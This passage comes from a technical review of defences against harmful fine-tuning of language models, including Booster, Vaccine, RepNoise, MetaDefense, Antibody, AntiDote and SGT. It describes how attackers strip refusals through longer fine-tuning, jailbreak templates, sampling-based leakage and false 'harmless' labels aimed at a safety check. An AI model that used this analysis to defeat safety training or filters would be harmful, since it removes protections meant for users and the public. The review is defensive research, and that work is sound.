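Tamirisa and colleagues blame contaminated training data. TAR's training includes ordinary instructions and answers to preserve the model's general usefulness, but these contained a significant amount of the material that TAR was supposed to suppress. The model was therefore learning to withhold the knowledge in one part of its training and to provide it in another. Instruction data normally use a chat format, which may be why the model still provided the knowledge in that format.

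After they cleaned the data and retrained TAR with the same method and settings, the weakness disappeared. Qi and colleagues confirmed this on the second released model, but found that it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Poor training data can therefore cause a failure that looks like a flaw in the method. Cleaning the data may not help with attack templates, though, because an attacker can choose any wording, whereas a developer knows the model's chat format in advance and can train on it.

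### Longer training

The attacks so far mostly change the kind of fine-tuning. An attacker can also simply do more of it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that current defences are bound to weaken as training continues, because each one prepares for a limited attack. They divide 15 defences into four loss families, according to the mathematical form of their training objectives:

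| Loss family | What the defence prepares for or relies on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A disturbance of limited size | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA |
| T2 | The activations that harmful text produces at the time of the defence | RepNoise |
| T3 | A short simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, TAR, CTRAP |
| T4 | A trained link between harmful and harmless abilities, so that learning the first damages the second | SDD, SEAM |

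Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster therefore fall into three families. In all of them, the developer's loss shapes the weights only until release. The attacker then minimises a different loss, which does not keep the model near the weights where the defence works. If a defence makes the harmful loss flat within a distance r of the released weights, and each of the attacker's updates moves the weights by at most s, the defence covers any attack of up to r/s updates. After more updates, the model can leave the flat region, where the developer's training no longer provides any assurance.

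This argument is similar to the coverage explanation for templates. Longer training moves the weights beyond what the defence prepared for, just as an unseen template does with the request. A defence could fail in either case without having any special difficulty with jailbreak wording.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Besides Vaccine and Booster, they included:

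- VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily.
- An unlearning method that they adapted to protect refusals.
- CTRAP and SDD, which are meant to make the whole model deteriorate if someone trains it on harmful data.

The attacker fine-tuned the model for three passes through 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, with no harmless data, at one of three learning rates. The model saw harmful examples 27,000 times, compared with 2,000 in the default attack from the Booster experiments. All the requests were direct. At 21 points during each run, a judge rated the model's answers to 1,000 new requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The experimenters also measured general capability with 600 questions from four standard benchmarks.

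Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs on defended models, by an average of 0.372. The average is more informative than the count, because the count includes rises as small as 0.022, and a defence that slows an attack without stopping it could still be useful. The defences failed most clearly on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

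Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences delay harmful fine-tuning, but even this may overstate their effect. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as without a defence.

Results on the other models varied more, and harmfulness alone can be misleading. These four examples are from the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability, before → after |
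|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 (from 0.013) | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 (from 0.028) | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine gave the attacker a model that was both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, the attack restored harmful answers but made the model somewhat less capable. With VAA on Qwen3, the attack reduced capability almost to the level of guessing, at least on four-option questions, so the resulting model would be of little use.

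VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general pattern, since harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate. But even before any attack, this model scored only 0.425 for capability, more than a third below the undefended Zephyr's 0.664. Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether the protection would survive a longer attack.

The experiments used only one random seed per attack, which is a serious limitation given how much shuffling affected RepNoise and TAR. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because all 72 runs moved in the same direction, but it could explain smaller differences between defences and perhaps the result for VAA on Zephyr. The experiments also used only one attack dataset, and the settings for some defences were chosen using the same capability questions that appear in the results.

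The six did not include RepNoise or any other member of its loss family. The only direct evidence comes from the RepNoise paper, where two passes through 10,000 harmful examples could defeat the defence at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, while one pass left harmfulness at 0.12. This suggests that RepNoise is also vulnerable to longer training, although two passes did not defeat it at lower learning rates.

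These attacks matter most for released weights. Vaccine and Booster were designed for a hosted service where a small share of the customer's data is harmful, and training for three passes on 9,000 examples, all of them harmful, goes well beyond that. With a template, 100 harmful examples were enough in Jiang and Pan's experiments, so templates remain the more serious problem for a provider that limits the size of each job.

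### Answers chosen partly at random

A defence can also appear to survive an attack because of how the experimenter generates the test answers. At each point in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable one. Chatbots more often use sampling, in which the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities

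P(i) = e^{z_i/T} / Σ_j e^{z_j/T}

Here z_i is the model's score for token i, and T is the temperature. Raising T makes unlikely tokens more likely, and lowering it towards zero brings the results closer to greedy decoding.

*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (ICML 2026) reports that, after a harmful fine-tuning attack, a Booster model can look safe with greedy decoding but fail with sampling. The attack moves probability from tokens that begin a refusal to tokens that begin a compliant answer. As long as a refusal token remains the most probable, greedy decoding still picks it. The paper calls this "compliant leakage".

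For example, using invented figures, suppose that after an attack the first token of the answer begins a refusal with probability 0.6 and a compliant answer with probability 0.4. With greedy decoding, the model always refuses. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces a compliant opening 40% of the time, so a user who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 only reduces the chance per attempt to 31%. A test that records one greedy answer per request can therefore miss almost all of the damage.

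The paper attributes the problem to Booster's penalty, which is based on individual tokens and only one step of an attack. Averaging the loss over tokens may make this worse. If an attack raises the probability of a compliant first token from 0.01 to 0.4, the loss on that token falls by ln 40, or about 3.7. In a 100-token answer, this lowers the average loss by only 0.037. The penalty could therefore be small even though the model has become much more likely to start complying, and refusal is most concentrated at the start of the answer.

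Measurements on other models support the idea that a defence can leave refusals in this intermediate state. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measures the total probability of 22 common refusal openings in five code-writing models. Harmful fine-tuning cut this probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, so the undefended models would usually comply under both greedy decoding and sampling. With the paper's own defence, the range after the attack was 0.34–0.77. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probability was 0.86 before the attack, 0.05 after it, and 0.59 after the same attack with the defence. A greedy test might count the defended model as fully protected, but about two in five sampled answers would not begin with a listed opening. Some of those answers would still be refusals in different words.

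Sampling can weaken refusals without any attack, so Booster may not be responsible for the whole difference. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests this on requests that models refuse under greedy decoding. At an unusually high temperature of 2, 43% of sampled answers departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal. When a model's greedy answer was harmless but not a refusal, sampling seldom made it harmful. Isolating Booster's contribution would require comparing it with plain safety training under both greedy decoding and sampling, before and after the same attack.

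When Akram and colleagues sampled their test answers, their Booster model still refused half of the harmful prompts after an attack. This suggests that Booster does not always collapse under sampling, but they did not report greedy answers for comparison. Their results also varied between two runs with identical training and test settings, in which their combination of Vaccine and Booster kept 20% of its refusals once and 40% the other time.

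The same concern applies to the RepNoise paper and to Zloczower and colleagues' study. Both used greedy decoding, so their harmfulness scores may understate the harmful output a user would see after asking the same question several times.

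## What could close the gap?

A check that runs while the model is in use comes closest to closing the gap. Jiang and Pan proposed one, MetaDefense, and compared it with the older defences. With it, a Llama2-7B model had harmful scores between 1.7 and 7.2 on the three unseen templates, compared with 50 to 64 for Booster. But the check only works while the provider runs the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. Newer training methods aim to protect released weights as well, but most of their published results concern direct requests.

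### How MetaDefense works

MetaDefense uses a single model to answer requests and to judge them. Each request goes through four steps:

1. The system adds a question to the request, "Is this query harmful or harmless? It is 100%", and compares the probabilities the model gives to "harmful" and "harmless" as the next word.
2. If "harmful" is more probable, the system returns a fixed refusal and the model never starts its answer.
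3. Otherwise, the model writes the first k tokens of an answer, where k = γ × P(harmless).
4. The system asks the same question about the partial answer. If "harmful" is more probable, it stops the answer and adds a warning. If not, it uses the new probability to set the next interval and continues.

With γ at the suggested value of 32, a model that gives "harmless" a probability of 0.75 writes 24 tokens before the next check, and a lower probability means fewer tokens. The user keeps whatever the model wrote before the stop, which could be a sentence or so of a harmful answer.

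The model has to learn to make these judgements. Jiang and Pan trained it on the same 10,000 examples they used for the other defences, with the question and the correct label inserted after the request or at a random point in the answer. All the harmful requests were in direct form. The questions alone are not enough. When they put the same questions to a Llama2-7B without this training, its harmful scores after fine-tuning on news topics ranged from 56.9 to 71.2.

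### Results on unseen templates

The table gives MetaDefense's harmful scores after the usual attack with 10% harmful data. The scores are averages over film reviews, news topics and maths problems, except those for Llama2-7B-chat, which cover only news topics.

| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
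| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

MetaDefense's worst average score was 11.1, for refusal suppression on Qwen, compared with 55.5 for plain safety training. These are single runs, but the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs in other experiments. MetaDefense also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cut the score for prefix injection after harmful fine-tuning from 54.0 to 1.5.

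MetaDefense also stops templates that work as ordinary jailbreaks. After fine-tuning on clean news articles, the plainly trained Llama2-7B scored 70.3 with prefix injection, and the MetaDefense model scored 0.6.

Longer fine-tuning barely weakened the check. On Qwen, with news topics and prefix injection, the score was 2.0 after 20 passes through the data, 2.1 after 50 and 2.4 after 100. With plain safety training, it had reached 74.3 by 100 passes. The check's stability is surprising because the customer's fine-tuning changes the same model that makes the judgements. It may hold up because the customer's data never contain the checking question, so nothing in them directly trains the model to answer it differently.

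Most of the protection comes from judging the request. The next table shows the scores on Llama2-7B with one or both checks.

| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request check only | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Answer check only | 25.1 | 10.4 | 32.8 | 26.6 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.1 |

Adding the answer check lowers the score by at most 1.5 points. These templates leave the harmful question visible. The check might matter more for requests that disguise their purpose, where the harm would show mainly in the answer.

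Two other methods that act during answering did much worse than MetaDefense, so acting at that stage is not enough. CaC prompts the model to criticise its finished answer and write a new one. Backtracking trains the model to produce a special token that discards an unsafe answer, and then to start again. On Qwen, with news topics, CaC scored between 55.4 and 69.6 on the unseen templates and Backtracking between 42.9 and 63.5. Backtracking relies on the model to produce the token unprompted, whereas MetaDefense asks the model a question and enforces the answer.

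### What MetaDefense costs, and how an attacker might beat it

MetaDefense adds little overhead. It uses the same 26.3 gigabytes of memory as the undefended model, and the average maths problem took 3.67 seconds, compared with 3.62 after plain safety training. With refusal suppression, harmful requests took 0.56 seconds instead of the usual 4.77 because the model seldom wrote an answer. Accuracy on the customer's tasks stayed within about a point of plain training on Llama2-7B and was about six points higher on Qwen.

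It is less clear how often the check would refuse harmless requests. Accuracy on high-school chemistry questions was about the same as after plain training, so the check does not seem to refuse technical questions in general. But exam questions rarely sound like requests for help with something dangerous, and a filter is most likely to wrongly refuse harmless questions that do.

MetaDefense is also untested on harmful requests from sources other than BeaverTails, which supplied its harmful training examples. The reported attacks used questions similar to those examples. The simple classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained on BeaverTails did badly on other datasets. MetaDefense might do better because it trains the whole model, but its near-zero scores on direct requests are not evidence of this.

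Jiang and Pan tested one attack aimed at MetaDefense's check. The attacker put "This is a harmless query" before each harmful request in the fine-tuning data and a similar phrase in the answer. MetaDefense's score on Qwen stayed at or below 0.2. However, the test used direct requests, so it did not cover attacks that combine false labels with an unseen template.

A customer could also train the model to give the wrong verdict by uploading harmful requests followed by the checking question and the word "harmless". The false labels in Jiang and Pan's test were ordinary sentences, so they did not train the model's answer to the checking question in this way. The question's wording is in the published code, but a provider could keep its own version secret or search uploads for it.

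None of this matters to someone who runs the weights on their own computer, because they can leave out the questions. Without the questions, the model may even be less safe than a plainly trained one. The training loss, as the paper defines it, covers the text of the answers as well as the labels, so the model is trained to write compliant answers to 2,500 harmful requests. The paper doesn't report a harmful score with both checks switched off.

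### Using a separate filter

A separate moderation model avoids one of these problems because fine-tuning on the customer's data does not change it. Jiang and Pan built such a classifier from a second language model. On Llama2-7B, it missed fewer harmful requests than MetaDefense in all four forms, but it doubled memory use to 52.6 gigabytes.

They also combined Booster with LLaMA-Guard, a moderation model from Meta that judges requests and answers. These are average harmful scores on Llama2-7B:

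| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 3.5 | 63.6 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Booster with LLaMA-Guard | 2.6 | 22.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |

LLaMA-Guard removed 65% of the remaining harmful answers with prefix injection and 46% with each of the other two templates. The combination was much safer than Booster alone but still gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the wrapped requests.

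The comparison probably understates LLaMA-Guard's performance. A moderation model trained on BeaverTails classifies the answers as harmful or not, and MetaDefense was also trained on BeaverTails labels, while LLaMA-Guard uses its own policy. In a test of LLaMA-Guard without Booster on Llama2-7B-chat, the harmful score was 27.2 even for direct requests. That is high for a filter built to recognise harmful requests, so some of the apparent misses may reflect different definitions of harm.

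Like MetaDefense, a separate filter does nothing for released weights. The person running the model decides whether to use it.

### Combining defences

Combining alignment-stage defences has achieved little so far. In the Booster paper, using Vaccine and Booster together lowered the average harmful score only from 45.1 to 41.2, and all the requests were direct.

Akram and colleagues tested a similar hybrid, VaccineBooster, on Llama2-7B. At each training step, it computes the gradient for the refusals with Vaccine's perturbations in place, then adds Booster's penalty. Each step takes about four passes through the model, compared with one for plain training. They fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples, gave it ten direct harmful requests, and scored the answers with OpenAI's moderation system, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1.

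| | Moderation score | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster | 0.401 | 50% |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 0.329 | 40% |

The hybrid's answers were rated less harmful, but it did not refuse more often. Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine mainly affects the content of the answers, while Booster mainly preserves refusals. Ten requests are too few to establish this, since refusal rates of 50% and 20% are five refusals and two, a difference they found was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

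A more basic problem is that they gave Booster's penalty a weight λ of 0.001 and never tried more than 0.1, far below the weights that worked in the Booster paper. Booster therefore probably had almost no effect in the hybrid, and their "Booster" model may differ little from a plainly trained one. They did not compare against a plainly trained model, so the study is weak evidence about whether the two defences work well together.

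Combining defences from different stages looks more promising. Jiang and Pan added the jailbreak defence RobustKV to two of the alignment-stage defences. They used Llama2-7B-chat, with news topics as the customer's task.

| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 3.4 | 58.7 | 25.7 | 67.6 |
| RepNoise with RobustKV | 2.6 | 41.1 | 5.9 | 56.6 |
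| Vaccine | 13.9 | 61.8 | 39.9 | 60.1 |
| Vaccine with RobustKV | 13.2 | 59.9 | 22.9 | 56.6 |

Against the role-play template, RepNoise and RobustKV together scored 5.9, far below the 25.7 for RepNoise alone and the 31.7 for RobustKV alone. The combination was much less effective against the other two templates. RobustKV also runs while the model is answering, so an attacker who has the weights can remove it.

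Nguyen and colleagues tested a second pairing, which worked very well against direct requests. It used Booster for the safety training and Lisa for the customer's fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between the customer's examples and safety examples, and limits how far the weights move. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score on Llama2-7B averaged 13.1 with Booster alone, 16.6 with Lisa alone and 1.8 with both, across film reviews, news topics and maths problems. On Gemma2-9B, the averages were 23.3, 27.0 and 2.7. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the pairing on unseen templates. The pairing also requires the provider to run the fine-tuning, because an attacker working alone would have no reason to use Lisa.

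### Antibody

Nguyen and colleagues built their own method, Antibody, in a similar way, with one half in the safety training and the other in the customer's fine-tuning. The first half uses a Booster-style penalty whose weight changes from step to step. It also simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards. The second half reduces the influence of suspicious examples in the customer's data. For each example, it compares the probability of the customer's answer y with that of a standard refusal:

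r = log [ P(y | x) / P(refusal | x) ]

It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 within each batch:

w_i = e^{r_i/τ} / Σ_j e^{r_j/τ}

The constant τ controls how much the weights differ, and the experiments set it to 1. Suppose a batch has two examples, a film review with r = 2 and a harmful request with r = −1. The review gets a weight of 0.95 and the harmful request 0.05, so the model learns almost entirely from the review.

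Antibody did very well in the standard tests. When Llama2-7B was fine-tuned on maths problems with 20% harmful data, Antibody's harmful score (lower is better) was 1.2, compared with 9.1 for Booster and 23.9 for plain safety training. On open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, it scored 24.2, better than Booster's 36.9 but worse than Lisa's 11.4.

The paper does not test the method on unseen templates, where it may fail because its weights depend on the model assigning a higher probability to a refusal than to the harmful answer. A template that weakens refusals could reverse that and give the harmful example as much influence as a harmless one. In the closest test, Nguyen and colleagues poisoned the customer's data with 100 harmful examples from another source. Their scores r were still mostly lower than those of the harmless examples. Measuring r for harmful requests wrapped in a template,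 before any fine-tuning, would take little compute and show whether the template defeats the method.

An open-weight model would lose most of the benefit. In the maths test, the new penalty alone gave a score of 13.0, no better than Booster. Adding the weights during fine-tuning lowered it to 4.4, and training the model to refuse after a simulated attack lowered it to 1.2. Nguyen and colleagues also added this refusal training to Booster without changing the fine-tuning stage. It lowered the score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500.

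Antibody is also slow. Its safety training took 5.8 hours, compared with 5.1 for Booster and 1.0 for plain training. The provider then spends extra time on every customer's job, which took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. The Antibody paper acknowledges that the method becomes less effective at high learning rates.

### AntiDote

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal), a separate method despite the similar name, is designed for released weights. It trains the model against a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork reads the model's activations on a harmful request and produces a LoRA patch intended to make the model comply. The two are trained in alternation, so the hypernetwork learns to produce more damaging patches while the model learns to prefer the safe answer even with the patch in place.

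Both use the same loss:

L = −log σ( log P(safe answer) − log P(harmful answer) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). If the difference in the brackets is 2, the loss is 0.13. If a patch reverses the preference and makes the difference −2, the loss rises to 2.13. The hypernetwork tries to raise this loss and the model tries to lower it. Separate training on ordinary text, without the patch, preserves general ability.

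Booster and TAR simulate an attack by taking training steps, whereas AntiDote's hypernetwork simulates one faster by producing a patch directly. For a 12-billion-parameter model, Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote took slightly longer than Booster but needed 73.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 82.5.

AntiDote was tested on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data with 20% harmful examples. The average harmful score (lower is better) was 38.6 for plain safety training, 9.6 for Booster and 7.4 for AntiDote. AntiDote improves only slightly on Booster, which later failed against attack templates. On Aya expanse-8B, AntiDote did slightly worse than Booster (9.8 against 9.6).

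Sanyal and colleagues also tested the defences against 52 kinds of attack, including role play and strings of characters designed to break refusals. AntiDote kept harmfulness scores low against most of them, but Booster and TAR did slightly better against hypothetical framing and requests hidden among distracting instructions. The researchers suggest that these two attacks make the model's activations look normal, which hides the attacks from a defence trained to react to unusual activations.

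This is the broadest test of attack wording for any of the newer training methods, but it measures something different from Jiang and Pan's test. The paper calls the tested models "aligned models" and does not say that the researchers first fine-tuned them on harmful requests in the same templates, so the results seem to measure resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. The main paper also shows the results as a colour-coded chart, which makes the size of the differences hard to judge.

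The requests used to test AntiDote after fine-tuning came from five sources, including a study of jailbreak prompts collected online. Separate scores for each source could show whether AntiDote's protection holds when the wording changes. However, they would only cover attacks that use a template at test time and not in the fine-tuning data.

### The safety guidance trigger

*SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts by finding a vector, called a safety guidance trigger, that makes the model refuse a harmful request when inserted into it. Training adjusts the vector's numbers directly while the model's weights stay fixed, so the trigger is not a word that anyone could type.

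They then train a copy of the model to behave as if the trigger were always present for harmful requests. The original model receives the request with the trigger, the copy receives the request alone, and training reduces the distance between their activations in all L layers:

(1/L) Σ_l ‖h_l(copy, request) − h_l(original, request with trigger)‖²

Another loss term keeps the activations for harmless requests away from those of a refusing model. The released model does not need the trigger, so an attacker has no separate component to remove. Unlike RepNoise, this method gives the activations for harmful requests a definite target, which is the activations of a model that is refusing.

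Shin and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-8B on harmful examples. They then used GPT-5.1 to rate the model's answers to BeaverTails questions from 1 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful).

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.09 | 3.39 | 3.64 | 3.75 |
| RepNoise | 1.06 | 2.36 | 3.46 | 3.71 |
| Vaccine | 1.11 | 2.60 | 3.31 | 3.82 |
| Booster | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.85 | 3.26 |
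| SGT | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.56 | 3.08 |

SGT did best at every point, but its lead over Booster was small. After 500 steps it had lost most of its protection, so it slows an attack on released weights but doesn't prevent it. On questions from another dataset, AEGIS, its lead over Booster was larger after 100 steps (1.37 against 2.12) and again fairly small after 500 (2.73 against 3.07).

These results do not separate direct requests from requests in a template, so they do not answer the main question. The safety data are promising, however, because Shin and colleagues used WildGuardMix, which includes jailbreak prompts as well as direct requests. If their training examples included some of those jailbreak prompts, SGT could have learned to refuse requests in more than one form.

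### Safety data with more varied wording

The most obvious remedy is to put harmful requests in many templates during safety training. Neither Jiang and Pan nor Nguyen and colleagues tried this, and it does not appear in the original papers on Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster. To test it properly, a developer would train each defence on several templates and then attack it with one left out of training.

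RepNoise resisted an attack from another dataset once its developers had added questions from that dataset to the defence. In Yu and colleagues' tests, refusals often carried over to templates even without such additions, at least before any harmful fine-tuning. Training on a range of templates might extend that protection and make it last longer. But an attacker can write a new template after the developer has finished, so success against the templates in the training data would be weak evidence of protection against new ones.

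The model might also learn to refuse the template instead of the harmful request inside it. A model trained on a role-play template only with harmful questions could start refusing all role play. The safety data would therefore need harmless requests in the same templates, paired with ordinary answers.

More variety probably also requires more data. Nguyen and colleagues trained Booster on datasets of different sizes, each with equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers. Its average harmful score after fine-tuning was 13.1 with 4,972 of each, 25.0 with 2,500 and 39.3 with 1,000. A developer who divided 5,000 requests among five forms would have only 1,000 in each. Some of what the model learns from one form would carry over to the others, but adding wrapped requests to the existing data seems safer than replacing direct ones. Booster and RepNoise also need a compliant answer for each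 new request, but the developer can reuse the answers from the direct requests, so the main extra requirement would be computing time.

A hosted provider has another option, because it can see the customer's data before training on them. Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeStyle, which adds a small amount of safety data written in the same style as the customer's examples. A provider could do the same with templates by finding wording that many uploaded examples share and adding refusals wrapped in it. The attacker's template would then no longer be unseen. This approach would not help with released weights, and an attacker could try to avoid it by using a different template at test time.

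### Removing the knowledge before safety training

All these methods depend on the model detecting a harmful request or tending to refuse it. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. No template can then extract that knowledge, however someone words the request.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the existing defences it compared, which are applied after pre-training. It found no loss of unrelated abilities.

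This is the strongest result for released weights, since an attacker has to find suitable text and teach the model the missing subject, rather than just restore access to it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker with enough data and computing power could presumably also train the knowledge back in.

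Filtering suits specialised knowledge that appears in a small, recognisable part of the training data. It would help much less with many of the harms in BeaverTails, because a model doesn't need rare technical knowledge to write an insult, a threat or a fraudulent email. A developer could not remove everything relevant to these harms without removing much of what makes the model useful. For such requests, the filtered model would still depend on its refusals, which a template could weaken.

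Filtering also requires a developer to decide what to remove before pre-training, the most expensive stage of building a model. It cannot repair an existing model, whereas MetaDefense, AntiDote and SGT can all start from one.
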